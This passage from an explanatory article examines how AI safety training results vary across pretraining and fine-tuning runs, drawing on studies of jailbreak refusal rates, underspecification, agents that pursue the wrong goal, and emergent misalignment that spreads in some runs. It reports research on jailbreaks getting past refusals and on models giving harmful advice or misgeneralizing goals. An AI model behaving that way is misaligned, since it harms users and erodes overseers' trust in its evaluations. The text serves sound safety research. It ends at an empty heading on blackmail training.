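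The first term is the variance between base models, and the second is the average variance between fine-tuning runs that start from the same base model. A developer who repeats only the fine-tuning can estimate the second term but not the first.

Suppose half of all pretraining runs produce base models that fail on an average of 1% of inputs after safety fine-tuning, and the other half produce base models that fail on an average of 5%. The marginal error over full runs is 3%. A developer who fine-tunes one base model 100 times will find an average close to 1% or close to 5%, with a small error bar. Her result is correct for her base model, but it is about 2 percentage points off as an estimate of the average error for the whole procedure, including pretraining.

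### Safety data that someone wrote once

The textbook definition of marginal error assumes that the training data are a random sample from a population, as in the simulation by Hastie and colleagues. Safety data are often not a random sample, because someone writes them once, for a purpose.

In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to answer sensitive prompts more helpfully without becoming less safe. They first wrote eleven general principles by hand, under the supervision of a philosophy professor. A language model, GPT-5.4, then turned the principles into specific rules for each of five categories of harm. The model they wanted to improve used these rules to rewrite the prompts, then rewrote its own responses with the new prompts as a guide. They trained only on the rewritten responses that a judge model rated more helpful than the originals.

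Some of these steps are easy to repeat. The model picks its words partly at random, so it would write somewhat different responses a second time. The specific rules could also have come out differently. A second model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote an alternative set, and a philosophy professor who compared the two sets blind found both reasonable but preferred the one from GPT-5.4. The eleven principles are different because they are not a sample from any population of principles. Another philosopher might have written different ones, but nobody can say how likely any other set was.

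A developer in this position can treat her safety data as fixed. The marginal error is then well defined as an average over everything else, but it applies only to training on this dataset.

She can also create new datasets by drawing examples at random from her own, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and train a model on each. This method, the bootstrap, shows how much the result depends on which examples happened to be included, but not how much it depends on choices that shaped the whole dataset. If nobody thought to write examples about fraud against the elderly, every resampled dataset will lack them too.

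Or she can imagine other teams writing safety data from the same instructions. To claim that "this kind of safety training works", she needs to average the results over such teams, but she usually has data from only one.

The textbook premise sometimes holds, at least partly. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* used a random subset of Alpaca, a larger public dataset, so its researchers could have drawn a different subset. But the Alpaca examples came from a single effort to write them.

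### An experiment with 150 models

Chang and colleagues varied two of the levels, the pretraining run and the order of the fine-tuning examples, and compared the effects with that of changing the pretraining data. They used 25 data recipes, each a pretraining corpus with its own sources, filtering and mixing. An earlier project, DataDecide, had pretrained three base models with 1 billion weights on each recipe, from different seeds. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned every base model twice on the same data, in a different order each time, which gave 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models. Each recipe, together with the shared fine-tuning, is one training procedure. Its six models are six runs of that procedure, although each base model is shared by two of them.

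Every model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and a judge model, WildGuard, labelled the refusals. This gave a non-refusal rate for each model on each prompt. The researchers correlated these rates between pairs of models. A correlation of 1 means that the two models' rates rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that one model's rates don't help predict the other's.

With only 20 responses per prompt, even two identical models' measured rates would not correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each correlation by √(ρ_a × ρ_b), where ρ_a and ρ_b are the reliabilities of the two models' rates. They estimated each model's reliability from how well the rates in one half of its responses matched the rates in the other half.

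| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data recipe nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation in one model's rates that the other model's rates explain. This share is 97% for two models with the same base model, 66% for two with only the same data recipe, and 61% for two with neither in common. So a new pretraining run on the same data considerably changes which prompts get past a model's refusals, and also changing the data adds little. The three shares fell in the same order for all 25 data recipes.

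Separate runs agree partly because some prompts are hard for every model. The researchers could estimate and subtract this shared difficulty on 1,212 of the prompts. The gap in correlation between pairs of models with the same base model and pairs from separate pretraining runs then grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

These results could depend on the safety data used. Chang and colleagues therefore took the three base models of one recipe and repeated the fine-tuning with an equal number of safety examples from other public sources. The gap was 0.178 with the new safety data and 0.175 with the old, so the difference between pretraining runs appears with both datasets. But they compared models trained on the same safety data, so the comparison doesn't show how much changing that data would affect a model that starts from the same base.

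### Repeating a run from its own seed

Chang and colleagues tested whether reusing a pretraining run's seed would recreate the run. They pretrained one of the base models twice more, from the same starting weights and with the data in the same order, but on their own hardware. They then fine-tuned the new base models as before.

The resulting models correlated at 0.844 on average, with each other and with the models from the original run. For the same data recipe, the correlation was 0.814 between models from different pretraining seeds and 0.985 between models with the same base model. Using the same seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between those two figures. Graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, and the tiny rounding differences that result can grow over a long training run into a noticeably different model.

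The researchers also tested separately the two things that a pretraining seed controls, the starting weights and the order of the data. Sharing just one of them made no detectable difference. Models that shared only their starting weights and models that shared only their data order both correlated at 0.822, compared with 0.823 for models that shared neither.

This experiment repeated only one seed of one data recipe, and its intervals cover uncertainty about the prompts but not about how other base models would behave. Still, it suggests that hardware noise in pretraining has almost as large an effect as a new seed. If so, a developer who wants to hold the pretraining run fixed has to keep the weights, because the seed and the data are not enough to recreate them.

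### How often models fail

The correlations show whether two models fail on the same prompts, but they ignore how often each one fails overall. If one model complied 10 percentage points more often than another on every single prompt, their correlation would be 1. Chang and colleagues therefore also compared the models' average non-refusal rates and split the variance between them:

- The data recipe accounts for 49% of the variance (95% interval: 12% to 70%).
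- The base model within a data recipe accounts for 32% (16% to 59%).
- The order of the fine-tuning examples accounts for 19% (11% to 37%).

The data recipe has a large effect here, although it had little effect on which prompts worked. The order of the fine-tuning examples also matters more than one might expect from the correlation of 0.984. The 49% is a difference between procedures, and the remaining 51% is variance between runs. Nearly two thirds of that between-run variance comes from the pretraining run.

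With one model per data recipe, the standard error for the recipe's average is 3.44 percentage points. With three base models, each fine-tuned once, it falls to 1.99 points (3.44/√3). The other figures in the table below come from splitting the variance corresponding to the 3.44-point standard error in the ratio of 32 to 19. They are approximate because Chang and colleagues corrected for the judge's errors when calculating the variance shares but not the standard errors.

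| Design | Standard error for the data recipe's average | Standard error for one base model's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 base model, fine-tuned once | 3.44 | 2.1 |
| 1 base model, fine-tuned twice | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 1 base model, fine-tuned very many times | 2.7 | close to 0 |
| 3 base models, each fine-tuned once | 1.99 | 2.1 |

The two columns refer to different marginal errors. The left one averages over both pretraining and fine-tuning runs, and the right one only over fine-tuning runs from a given base model. More fine-tuning runs soon give a precise estimate of the right one, but they can't bring the error in estimating the left one below about 2.7 points.

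Researchers may repeat only the fine-tuning because it takes much less compute than pretraining. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights each, using about 15,000 GPU-hours per model. Manoranjan and colleagues fine-tuned a model ten times as large in about 19 GPU-hours, using a method that trains only a small set of added weights.

A standard error of 3.44 points makes it hard to compare the 25 data recipes, because their averages have a standard deviation of only 3.5 points. Chang and colleagues found that comparing one model from each of two recipes gave the opposite order to the recipes' six-model averages in 23.4% of comparisons. If the rates are roughly normally distributed, about 16% of comparisons would still give the opposite order with three base models per recipe.

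### Where models fail

Two runs can have the same overall failure rate and still fail on different prompts. This matters because the conditional error depends on how often each kind of prompt occurs in deployment:

Err_T(Q) = Σ_k q_k × f_T(k)

Here q_k is the share of inputs of kind k in Q, and f_T(k) is the model's failure rate on them. The weights q_k are fixed in a test and may be different in deployment. In the invented example below, two models trained by the same procedure answer prompts about medicine and computer security.

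| | Medicine | Computer security | Test: half of each | Deployment: 90% medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3% | 1% | 2% | 2.8% |
| Model 2 | 1% | 3% | 2% | 1.2% |

The two models look equally safe in the test, but in deployment the first fails more than twice as often as the second. If the procedure produces both kinds of model equally often, its marginal error is 2% in both settings, but the standard deviation between runs rises from zero in the test to 0.8 percentage points in deployment. So a developer who tests several runs and finds the same failure rate in all of them can't conclude that their failure rates will match in deployment. Such differences can arise whenever several models fit the training data equally well.

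In the experiment with 150 models, averaging over groups of prompts did not eliminate the differences between runs. The researchers grouped some of the prompts by jailbreak template, with 5 to 24 prompts in each group, and looked at pairs of groups where one model's non-refusal rates differed by 10 to 20 percentage points. Another model with the same base model reversed the order of the two groups 2.2% of the time, compared with 25.3% for a model from another pretraining run on the same data. Larger and more varied groups, such as all medical questions, might differ less between runs.

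The runs also share many weaknesses. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that were best at getting past one model's refusals and tried them on a second model, from a separate pretraining run on the same data. The second model's rate of failing to refuse was only about 7% lower than the first's. A deployment with many of the most difficult prompts would therefore raise both models' failure rates.

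All this evidence comes from small models of one family. For the main data recipe, the gap between models that share a base model and models from separate pretraining runs was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million, and 0.171 at 1 billion. Nobody has repeated the experiment with models near the size of commercial assistants, and the fine-tuning did not include reinforcement learning.

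The judge, WildGuard, is another weakness because it misses many refusals in responses to jailbreak prompts. By its labels, the average non-refusal rate was 52.8%, but Chang and colleagues estimate from a check of those labels that the true rate is about 27.8%. The rates and standard errors above are therefore on an inflated scale. To see whether the judge had also created the differences between runs, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models. With their labels, the correlation was still 0.156 higher between models with the same base model than between models from separate pretraining runs (95% interval: 0.036 to 0.294). With the judge's labels for the same responses, the difference was 0.203. The human labels support the main finding but leave its size quite uncertain.

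### Differences that arise after pretraining

Later stages of training can also produce large differences between runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* examined fine-tuning safety-trained models on harmless data, which tends to weaken their refusals. The researchers fine-tuned each of two models on each of two datasets five times, changing only the seed. They scored each resulting model by the share of 440 unsafe requests it fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model after four passes through the data, the five scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

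Part of the range probably comes from chance rather than the seed. The models picked their words partly at random in this test, so even five identical models would have received different scores. With 440 requests, chance alone would typically spread five scores over no more than 4 or 5 points. A range of 9 points therefore suggests that the models differed, but it is the largest from 20 combinations of model, dataset and number of passes, and the largest of 20 ranges is likely to be wider than a typical one even by chance. When the researchers removed the randomness from the responses, the scores still varied between seeds.

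Differences between runs can also stay hidden at one stage and appear at the next. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, took one partly pretrained model with 1 billion weights and continued its pretraining in six branches. Each branch received 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, about 1% as much as the model had already seen. All the branches then went through the same fine-tuning, which included some safety examples. Afterwards they scored within about one point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability.

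The researchers then trained every branch further on general preference data, which made all of them refuse less. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points in the branch whose last pretraining text was ordinary web text, and by 24.0 points in the branch whose last pretraining text was about safety. Across three seeds for the later stages, the standard deviations were 0.8 and 0.1 points, so the difference between the branches was far larger than the variation between seeds.

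Whether these branches count as runs of one procedure depends on how precisely the procedure specifies its data. If it specifies the final 500 million tokens, the branches come from six different procedures. If it specifies only pretraining on a certain number of tokens of good text, they are six runs of the same procedure, and the choice of final texts contributes to the between-run variance. A developer who tested the branches before the preference training would have found almost none of that variance.

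Lu and colleagues also found that the safety text protected refusals only if it came last. This is consistent with the finding by Chang and colleagues that sharing the order of the data made no detectable difference. An ordinary seed shuffles the whole corpus, so the last stretch of training contains much the same mixture in every run, whereas Lu and colleagues filled it with a single kind of text. The effect nearly disappeared when they applied the same 500 million tokens to a model that had already seen about 4 trillion, so it may be unimportant for models with very long pretraining.

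For reinforcement learning, Yu and colleagues trained one model with 7 billion weights from three seeds, although most of their main results come from single runs. The three resulting models gave unsafe responses to 6.8%, 6.2% and 7.6% of 2,000 adversarial prompts, compared with 19.8%, 21.2% and 18.1% for three runs of an earlier method. The gap between the methods is about 13 points, and the standard deviations between seeds are only 0.7 and 1.6 points, so the choice of seed is unlikely to explain the gap. The models answered an average of 94.1% of harmless requests under one method and 94.2% under the other, a difference that Yu and colleagues treat as noise.

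The small variation between the three defenders does not show that the full procedure is equally consistent. All three started from the same released model, so their spread excludes any variation from a new pretraining run. The model that judged them had also supplied the scores during training. With two independent judges, one defender's unsafe rate was 25.7% instead of 6.8%, and rates close to zero leave less room for runs to differ.

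### New responses from the same model

A single trained model can also give different responses to the same prompt, but this is not a difference between training runs. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (settings for how much chance affects the choice of words). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts led to different decisions, such as a refusal one time and a full answer another. A single response matched the most common decision for its prompt 92.4% of the time.

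The seeds in this experiment controlled the choice of words, not the weights, so Larsen's results concern how precisely one can measure the conditional error of a given model.

Researchers sometimes resample responses because retraining would take too much compute. Manoranjan and colleagues report that retraining all seven of their models from several seeds would have exceeded their computing budget, so they instead had two of the fine-tuned models answer the same 50 prompts five times each. A judge model rated the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B's response better than the original model's in 89.4% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points across the five rounds. For Phi-4, the figures were 70.7% and 3.1 points.

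These standard deviations measure something different from the ones that Yu and colleagues obtained from three training runs. With only 50 prompts per round, the choice of words alone can cause a standard deviation of up to 4.4 points for the Llama model and 6.4 for Phi-4, and the observed variation is no larger than that. Using more prompts per round would reduce this variation, but not the variation between training runs.

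Manoranjan and colleagues acknowledge that their check cannot replace retraining. It leaves out the order of the training examples, the rewritten responses used as training data, and the pretraining of the original models. Their fine-tuning settings list a single seed, 42. If a different seed had produced a Llama model that scored 10 points lower, the five rounds would have given the same results.

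## Why the two errors separate on new distributions

A single model's failure rate can be a good estimate of its training procedure's average failure rate on one kind of input and a poor estimate on another. In experiments that repeat the same training hundreds or thousands of times, runs usually have very similar error rates on new examples that resemble the training data, but their error rates can differ widely on other kinds of examples.

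### Runs that differ mostly by luck

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Jordan trained 60,000 networks at each of four training lengths, changing only the random seed. After the longest training, 64 passes through the data, the networks labelled 94.42% of the 10,000 test images correctly on average. The best and worst networks were 1.4 percentage points apart, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.15 points.

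A developer who saw these results might train many networks and keep the best one. To test whether this would work, Jordan split the test images into two halves. The networks in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half, and the best network on the first half scored below average on the second. The top networks had done well on particular images by chance and would have no advantage on new ones.

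This happens because a network's errors on different images are nearly independent. For any given image, some runs produce a network that gets it right and others a network that gets it wrong, but a network that gets one image wrong is hardly more likely than the others to get a second wrong. For example, 36.2% of the networks labelled one image correctly, and 60.7% labelled another correctly. If the errors were independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did.

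Write ε_i for the share of runs that get image i wrong, and n for the number of test images. If all errors were independent, the variance of the test error between runs would be

(1/n²) × Σ_i ε_i (1 − ε_i)

For the longest training, this gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. Chance differences that are independent from image to image therefore explain nearly all of the variation between runs. These differences average out over more images, so the runs would have almost the same error on an unlimited supply of new images.

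To estimate how much they would still differ, Jordan subtracts the variance due to independent luck from the observed variance:

σ̂² = n/(n − 1) × [ Var_T(err_S) − (1/n²) × Σ_i ε_i (1 − ε_i) ]

Here err_S is a network's error on the test set S. Jordan proves that σ̂² is an unbiased estimate of the between-run variance of the true error. For the longest training, the estimated standard deviation of the true error is 0.033 points, so its variance is about 20 times smaller than that of the test-set error. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, nearly every network's conditional error is within 0.1 points of the marginal error.

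The correction has to allow for the fact that all the networks saw the same test images. The usual formula for a random sample, p(1 − p)/n, predicts a standard deviation of 0.23 points, which is more than the networks showed, because it includes variation from drawing an easier or harder set of images. A researcher who gives several language models the same prompts needs Jordan's version, which requires enough runs to estimate how often each prompt leads to a failure.

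Jordan also proves a general result about when runs differ. In the notation used here, with x and x′ as two independent draws from Q, it is

Var_T( Err_T(Q) ) = E_{x, x′}[ Cov_T( L(x), L(x′) ) ]

The between-run variance equals the average covariance, across runs, between failures on two random inputs. Conditional errors therefore differ between runs only if a model that fails on one input is more likely to fail on others. If failures on different inputs are independent, every run has about the same number of failures. Between-run variance is large when a single chance event in training affects the model's behaviour on many inputs.

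### Unstable training and unfamiliar images

Networks trained for only four passes through the data differed more. Independent errors would have produced a standard deviation of 0.22 points on the test set, but the observed value was 0.56. Jordan estimates that the standard deviation of the true error was 0.52 points, so some of these networks really were better than others, even on images like those in the training data.

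Fine-tuning can be unstable in the same way. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an early language model, 1,000 times each on a small dataset of sentence pairs. The standard deviation of the true error was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one. Training several times and keeping the best result therefore makes sense for the larger model, but for the smaller one it would mostly select runs that were lucky on the validation examples.

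*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a case with a much larger model. Its researchers fine-tuned a model with 35 billion weights three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. All three resulting models reasoned in Greek every time, but their average test scores varied: two were near 76, and the third was 68.7. Three runs give only a rough estimate of this spread. The estimated standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

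Stable training does not guarantee agreement on unfamiliar inputs. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested each on five sets of images. The table gives the estimated standard deviation of the true error across runs, in percentage points.

| Test images | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|
| ImageNet's own validation images | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, new images chosen to match ImageNet | 0.071 |
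| ObjectNet, objects in unusual positions and settings | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, artistic versions of the objects | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, sketches of the objects | 0.257 |

The variance on sketches is about 57 times that on the validation images. The differences on sketches are still modest, since a typical network is within about a quarter of a point of the average. But Jordan calculates that a group of 50 networks will on average include two that differ by more than a full point on sketches, although all 50 would look the same on ordinary photographs.

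A network that did well on one unfamiliar set was usually no better than average on the others. For example, performance on ImageNet-Sketch explained about 0.1% of the variation on ObjectNet. The exception was ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, where performance on one explained 14% of the variation on the other, probably because both contain many sketch-like images. A developer who keeps the run that does best on one new distribution should therefore not expect it to do better than the other runs on a different one.

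Jordan connects these results with a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues. In a simple statistical model, they found that training runs can differ more on inputs unlike anything in the training data, because behaviour on those inputs depends more on the starting weights. An even simpler model can show how this works.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a model uses two cues to decide whether to refuse a request. The cue x1 is 1 if the request is harmful and −1 if it is harmless. The cue x2 is 1 if the request contains alarming words and −1 if it does not. The developer wants the model to rely on x1. But in the training data, every harmful request contains alarming words and no harmless one does, so x1 always equals x2.

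The model calculates w1·x1 + w2·x2 and refuses if the result is positive. Training adjusts the two weights to bring this output close to the correct answer, which is x1. With squared loss, the loss on one example is

½ (w1·x1 + w2·x2 − x1)²

In the training data, x2 = x1 and x1² = 1, so this simplifies to ½ (w1 + w2 − 1)². The loss depends only on the sum of the weights. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. With step size η, it makes the same change to both weights:

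w1 ← w1 − η (w1 + w2 − 1)

w2 ← w2 − η (w1 + w2 − 1)

The sum therefore approaches 1, and the difference w1 − w2 keeps its initial value. If a run starts with w1 = 0.5 and w2 = −0.1, it ends with 0.8 and 0.2. If it starts with w1 = 0.1 and w2 = 0.3, it ends with 0.4 and 0.6. Both models have zero training loss and give the correct answer to every request that resembles the training data.

In deployment, some users make harmful requests in innocent words, so x1 = 1 and x2 = −1. The output is then w1 − w2, which is positive only if w1 is greater than 0.5, since the weights add up to 1. The model that ended with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 refuses all such requests, and the model that ended with 0.4 and 0.6 complies with all of them.

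Now suppose the final value of w1 is normally distributed across runs, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The threshold of 0.5 is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, so 6.7% of runs produce a model that fails on every disguised request, and the rest produce models that never fail. If disguised requests make up 10% of deployment, the conditional error of each run is either 0 or 10%, and the marginal error, which is averaged over runs, is 0.067 × 10%, or 0.67%.

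More prompts like the training data would not help a tester, because every model answers them correctly. A single disguised request would show whether her own model is one of the bad ones, but not how common bad models are. Even if she trained five models and tried disguised requests on all of them, there would be a 71% chance that none failed.

Whether the two errors differ depends on how the final weights are distributed over runs:

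| Mean of w1 | Standard deviation of w1 | Runs that fail on disguised requests | Conditional error | Marginal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 6.7% | 0 or 10% | 0.67% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 50% | 0 or 10% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | almost none | 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | almost all | 10% | almost 10% |

In the last two rows, the runs start so close together that they all end up on the same side of the threshold. The training data still don't determine which of the two cues the model uses, but the starting weights lead every run to the same one.

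The developer can also settle the value of w1 − w2 by adding disguised requests to the training data. If these make up a share c of the examples, the loss depends on w1 − w2 as well as w1 + w2, and its only minimum is at w1 = 1 and w2 = 0. All runs then approach this solution, but may do so slowly. Each step shrinks the gap between the sum and its target by a fraction 2η(1 − c), but shrinks the gap between the difference and its target by only 2ηc. If 1% of the examples are disguised requests, the difference converges 99 times more slowly than the sum. If training stops as soon as the model does well on ordinary requests, the difference may have barely changed.

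The example shows how a run can be perfect on familiar inputs while its behaviour on others depends on chance. It also matches Jordan's result about covariance, because the random starting value of w1 − w2 determines the model's response to every disguised request, so all the failures occur in the same runs. A language model has billions of weights and can respond to many cues at once, so its failures are unlikely to divide this neatly.

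### Language models that learned different rules

The two-weight model is an example of *underspecification*. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain, much as a system with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions. These models can behave differently in deployment, although developers often treat them as interchangeable because their test scores match. Google Research's summary of the work, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, notes that behaviour in deployment can vary even between training runs.

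In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and used the same data, and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small added layer.

On new sentence pairs from the same source as the training data, every model got between 83.6% and 84.8% right. McCoy and colleagues then used pairs designed to detect reliance on a shortcut. In these pairs, the first sentence contains all the words of the second but does not imply it. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." A model will get this pair wrong if it compares only the words and ignores which noun is the subject and which is the object.

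| Sentence pairs | Lowest accuracy of any run | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| A prepositional phrase after the subject | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| A passive sentence turned into an active one | 0% | 4% | 1% |

On the swapped sentences, the conditional error ranged from 34% to 100%, averaging 81%. If such pairs made up a tenth of deployment, they would add 3.4 to 10 percentage points to a model's failure rate, depending on the run. Testing on the familiar pairs would not have revealed these failures, because every model was at least 93% accurate when the sentences shared all their words and the shortcut gave the right answer, whatever rule it had learned.

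These models' scores on the swapped pairs were spread over the whole range, rather than splitting into a good group and a bad group as the two-weight model's did, and most were far below the 50% expected from guessing. BERT is tiny by current standards, and newer models handle such sentences easily, but the experiment is still useful because it held so much fixed. McCoy and colleagues suspected that repeating the pretraining would increase the variation further. This fits the later results of Chang and colleagues, who found that the jailbreak template that worked best on one model remained the best in 67% of cases after a change in fine-tuning order but in only 27% after a new pretraining run.

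McCoy and colleagues suggest using models with a stronger built-in tendency towards the intended rule, or training data that cover more kinds of sentence. In the two-weight model, the first remedy would shift the starting weights, and the second would add examples in which the two cues disagree.

### Agents that pursue different goals

Underspecification can also affect what an agent tries to do. In a study of a simple maze game, researchers trained more than 1,000 agents, some of which learned to reach a yellow line. The researchers then let those agents choose between a line of another colour and a yellow gem. The training had never separated colour from shape, so an agent could have learned to look for either.

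Most of the 100 agents went for the yellow gem when the alternative was a red line. When the line was green, many went for the line and others for the gem, and both groups navigated the maze easily. The researchers traced much of this to how computers store images, in separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent could find the yellow line using only one of them, and which one it learned to use was arbitrary. To an agent that used the green channel, a green line could look as much like the goal as a yellow one.

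In these failures, the agent still acts skilfully in the new situation but pursues the wrong object. It may look competent until someone gives it a choice between that object and the intended one, whereas an agent that can't cope and wanders around lost is usually easy to notice.

The researchers also looked for rare cases by training 512 agents to reach a white line and testing them in 11 situations. Only one agent preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still fully capable of reaching its goal. One case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.005% to 1.1%, and finding one is less surprising because the researchers were searching for anything unusual. But the agent shows that a rare run can differ in its apparent goal and not only in how many mistakes it makes.

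### Misalignment that spreads in some runs

The midtraining experiments of O'Brien and colleagues are closer to the safety training of language models. They wrote documents about AI systems that behave badly in a special mode, marked by an invented word, and well at all other times. They midtrained a model on these documents, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for harmful advice while its instructions placed it in the special mode. They then tested the model with ordinary instructions to see whether the bad behaviour stayed in that mode, as they hoped it would.

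Whether misalignment stayed within the special mode often depended on the seed. The main set of documents covered three kinds of bad behaviour, and every reinforcement learning run with it kept misalignment close to zero under ordinary instructions. With each of the other sets, misalignment spread beyond the special mode in at least one run. It also spread in at least one run of a simpler method, which uses no special documents and only tells the model during training that it is supposed to give dangerous advice.

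Misalignment also began to rise several hundred training steps earlier in some runs than in others, and in some it never rose during the 2,000 steps of training. O'Brien and colleagues warn that the average curve combines runs at different stages of the same change, so no single run follows it. A related experiment also rewarded the models for following detailed instructions. They got steadily better at this in every run, and the average described the individual runs well.

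A low rate of misalignment at the end of training may therefore mean either that the method worked or that the run was slow, which makes the results harder to interpret as a share of safe and unsafe runs. With a fixed amount of training, however, a developer would still get very different models depending on the seed.

The consistent results with the main set of documents also came from repeating only the reinforcement learning. When O'Brien and colleagues repeated the midtraining with a new sample of the same kind and amount of text, the protection was much weaker. They conclude that chance affects whether midtraining produces lasting protection at all. The first result held when the reinforcement learning was repeated on one midtrained model, but it did not carry over to a second model midtrained the same way.

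O'Brien and colleagues also told three models from separate runs that they were *not* in the special mode, an instruction that never appeared in reinforcement learning. One model misbehaved on both sets of test questions. Another still gave risky advice but behaved better on general questions, and the third improved on both. None avoided misaligned behaviour completely. Three runs are too few to estimate how common each pattern is, but the differences between them show that the training did not determine how a model would respond to this instruction.

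### Evidence that runs end in the same place

A new distribution doesn't always separate the runs. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, which also made it misaligned on unrelated questions. They then varied the learning schedule, which sets how much the weights change at each point in training, to see whether a model could learn the financial advice equally well but behave better elsewhere.

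Zhang and colleagues searched for pairs of runs in which one model had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score, on a scale from 0 to 100. The largest advantage in alignment score was about 17 points on a set of 24 questions, but only about 4 points on 200 general questions and about 2 on 320 questions about harmful behaviour. They concluded that they had found no meaningfully better solution. Training loss largely determined the alignment score, and models that had learned the bad advice better tended to be more misaligned elsewhere.

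This is evidence that runs don't always diverge on new inputs. The test questions had little to do with finance, yet the models' average scores were close. The large gap on 24 questions also resembles the chance variation that Jordan found with CIFAR-10. The runs differed on particular questions, but most of the difference disappeared over a larger set. A researcher who compares seeds on a handful of questions could easily mistake chance variation for a difference between models.

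However, Zhang and colleagues varied the schedule but not the seed, and all of their runs started from the same released model. In the two-weight model, changing the schedule would make no difference either. Every step, whatever its size, changes both weights equally, so runs with the same starting weights end in the same place. The result therefore leaves open whether other starting points, such as models from separate pretraining runs, would lead to different behaviour. It also comes from only one model and one dataset.

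*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* varied the seed, and the two models that showed emergent misalignment consistently across seeds were among the largest of the 12 it tested. Larger models may therefore be more consistent, though two cases are weak evidence. The paper also found that models master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned, so two checkpoints from a single run can do equally well on the training task and behave differently on other inputs.

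### Does the path of training matter?

AI alignment researchers call this issue *path dependence*, meaning how sensitive a model's final behaviour is to the details of its training. If path dependence is low, the data and the model's design largely determine how it generalizes, so models from separate runs should generalize similarly. If it is high, small early differences between runs can persist and lead to models that generalize differently.

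Those who expect low path dependence can point to regularities in how models develop. Language models of many sizes suddenly form "induction heads", internal mechanisms that help them continue repeated patterns, at around the same point in training. Sudden changes like this, if they come late, could erase earlier differences between runs. Researchers also regularly reproduce each other's training results, which would be hard if small details had large effects.

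Those who expect high path dependence cite the instability of fine-tuned BERT models, the large differences between seeds in reinforcement learning, and evidence that earlier training can make a model less able to learn from later data. Low path dependence is also hard to prove, because one would have to show that two models behave the same way on practically all inputs, including untested ones.

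Jordan's experiments suggest that both sides can be right about the same networks. Jordan trained pairs of networks from the same seed but multiplied a single starting weight in one of them by 1.001. After 128 passes through the data, the two networks disagreed on an average of 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for networks from entirely different seeds. The tiny change altered which images a network got wrong almost as much as a new seed did. But for fully trained networks, the overall error rate hardly depended on the seed.

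The same safety training procedure may therefore be path-dependent for one deployment distribution Q and not for another. If a model's failures on Q come from many unrelated weaknesses, they will tend to average out, and one run can represent the others. If a large share of the failures depends on a single question that training left open, such as whether to refuse harmful requests phrased in innocent words, they won't average out.

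High path dependence would have an advantage for developers, although they would learn less from one run about other runs of the same procedure. If traits that appear early tend to last, a test halfway through a run is a better guide to the finished model, and an early correction is more likely to survive.

### When every run fails alike

Separate runs can also agree because they all share the same fault. McCoy and colleagues found this with passive sentences. If senators were helped by managers, it doesn't follow that the senators helped the managers, but across 100 models the conditional error on such cases ranged from 96% to 100%, and the marginal error was 99%. On the ordinary test data, all 100 models also got the same 526 of 9,815 sentence pairs wrong, some of them probably because the official answer was mistaken.

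*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* distinguishes such structural failures from underspecification. In a structural failure, the training data or the task steers every run towards the same wrong behaviour, or the training leaves out something every model needs. For example, safety training that covers only conversations may leave every model unprepared to refuse harmful tasks that involve tools. Structural failures correspond to the last row of the table for the two-weight model, where nearly every run relies on the wrong cue.

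When all runs fail in the same way, testing one model gives a good estimate of both errors if the test includes the inputs that cause the failures. A new seed won't produce a better model, so the developer has to change the training procedure. With underspecification, she might instead find a good model among several runs, though she would need the right test to recognize it.

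## What published results on safety training measure

When a model behaves better after safety training, the cause may be the training method, the luck of one run, or a test that resembles the training data. To tell these apart, a reader needs to know what the researchers trained, how many training runs each result is based on, what the error bars cover, and how much the test differed from the training data. Several prominent studies do not report the number of runs.

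### Training a model not to blackmail

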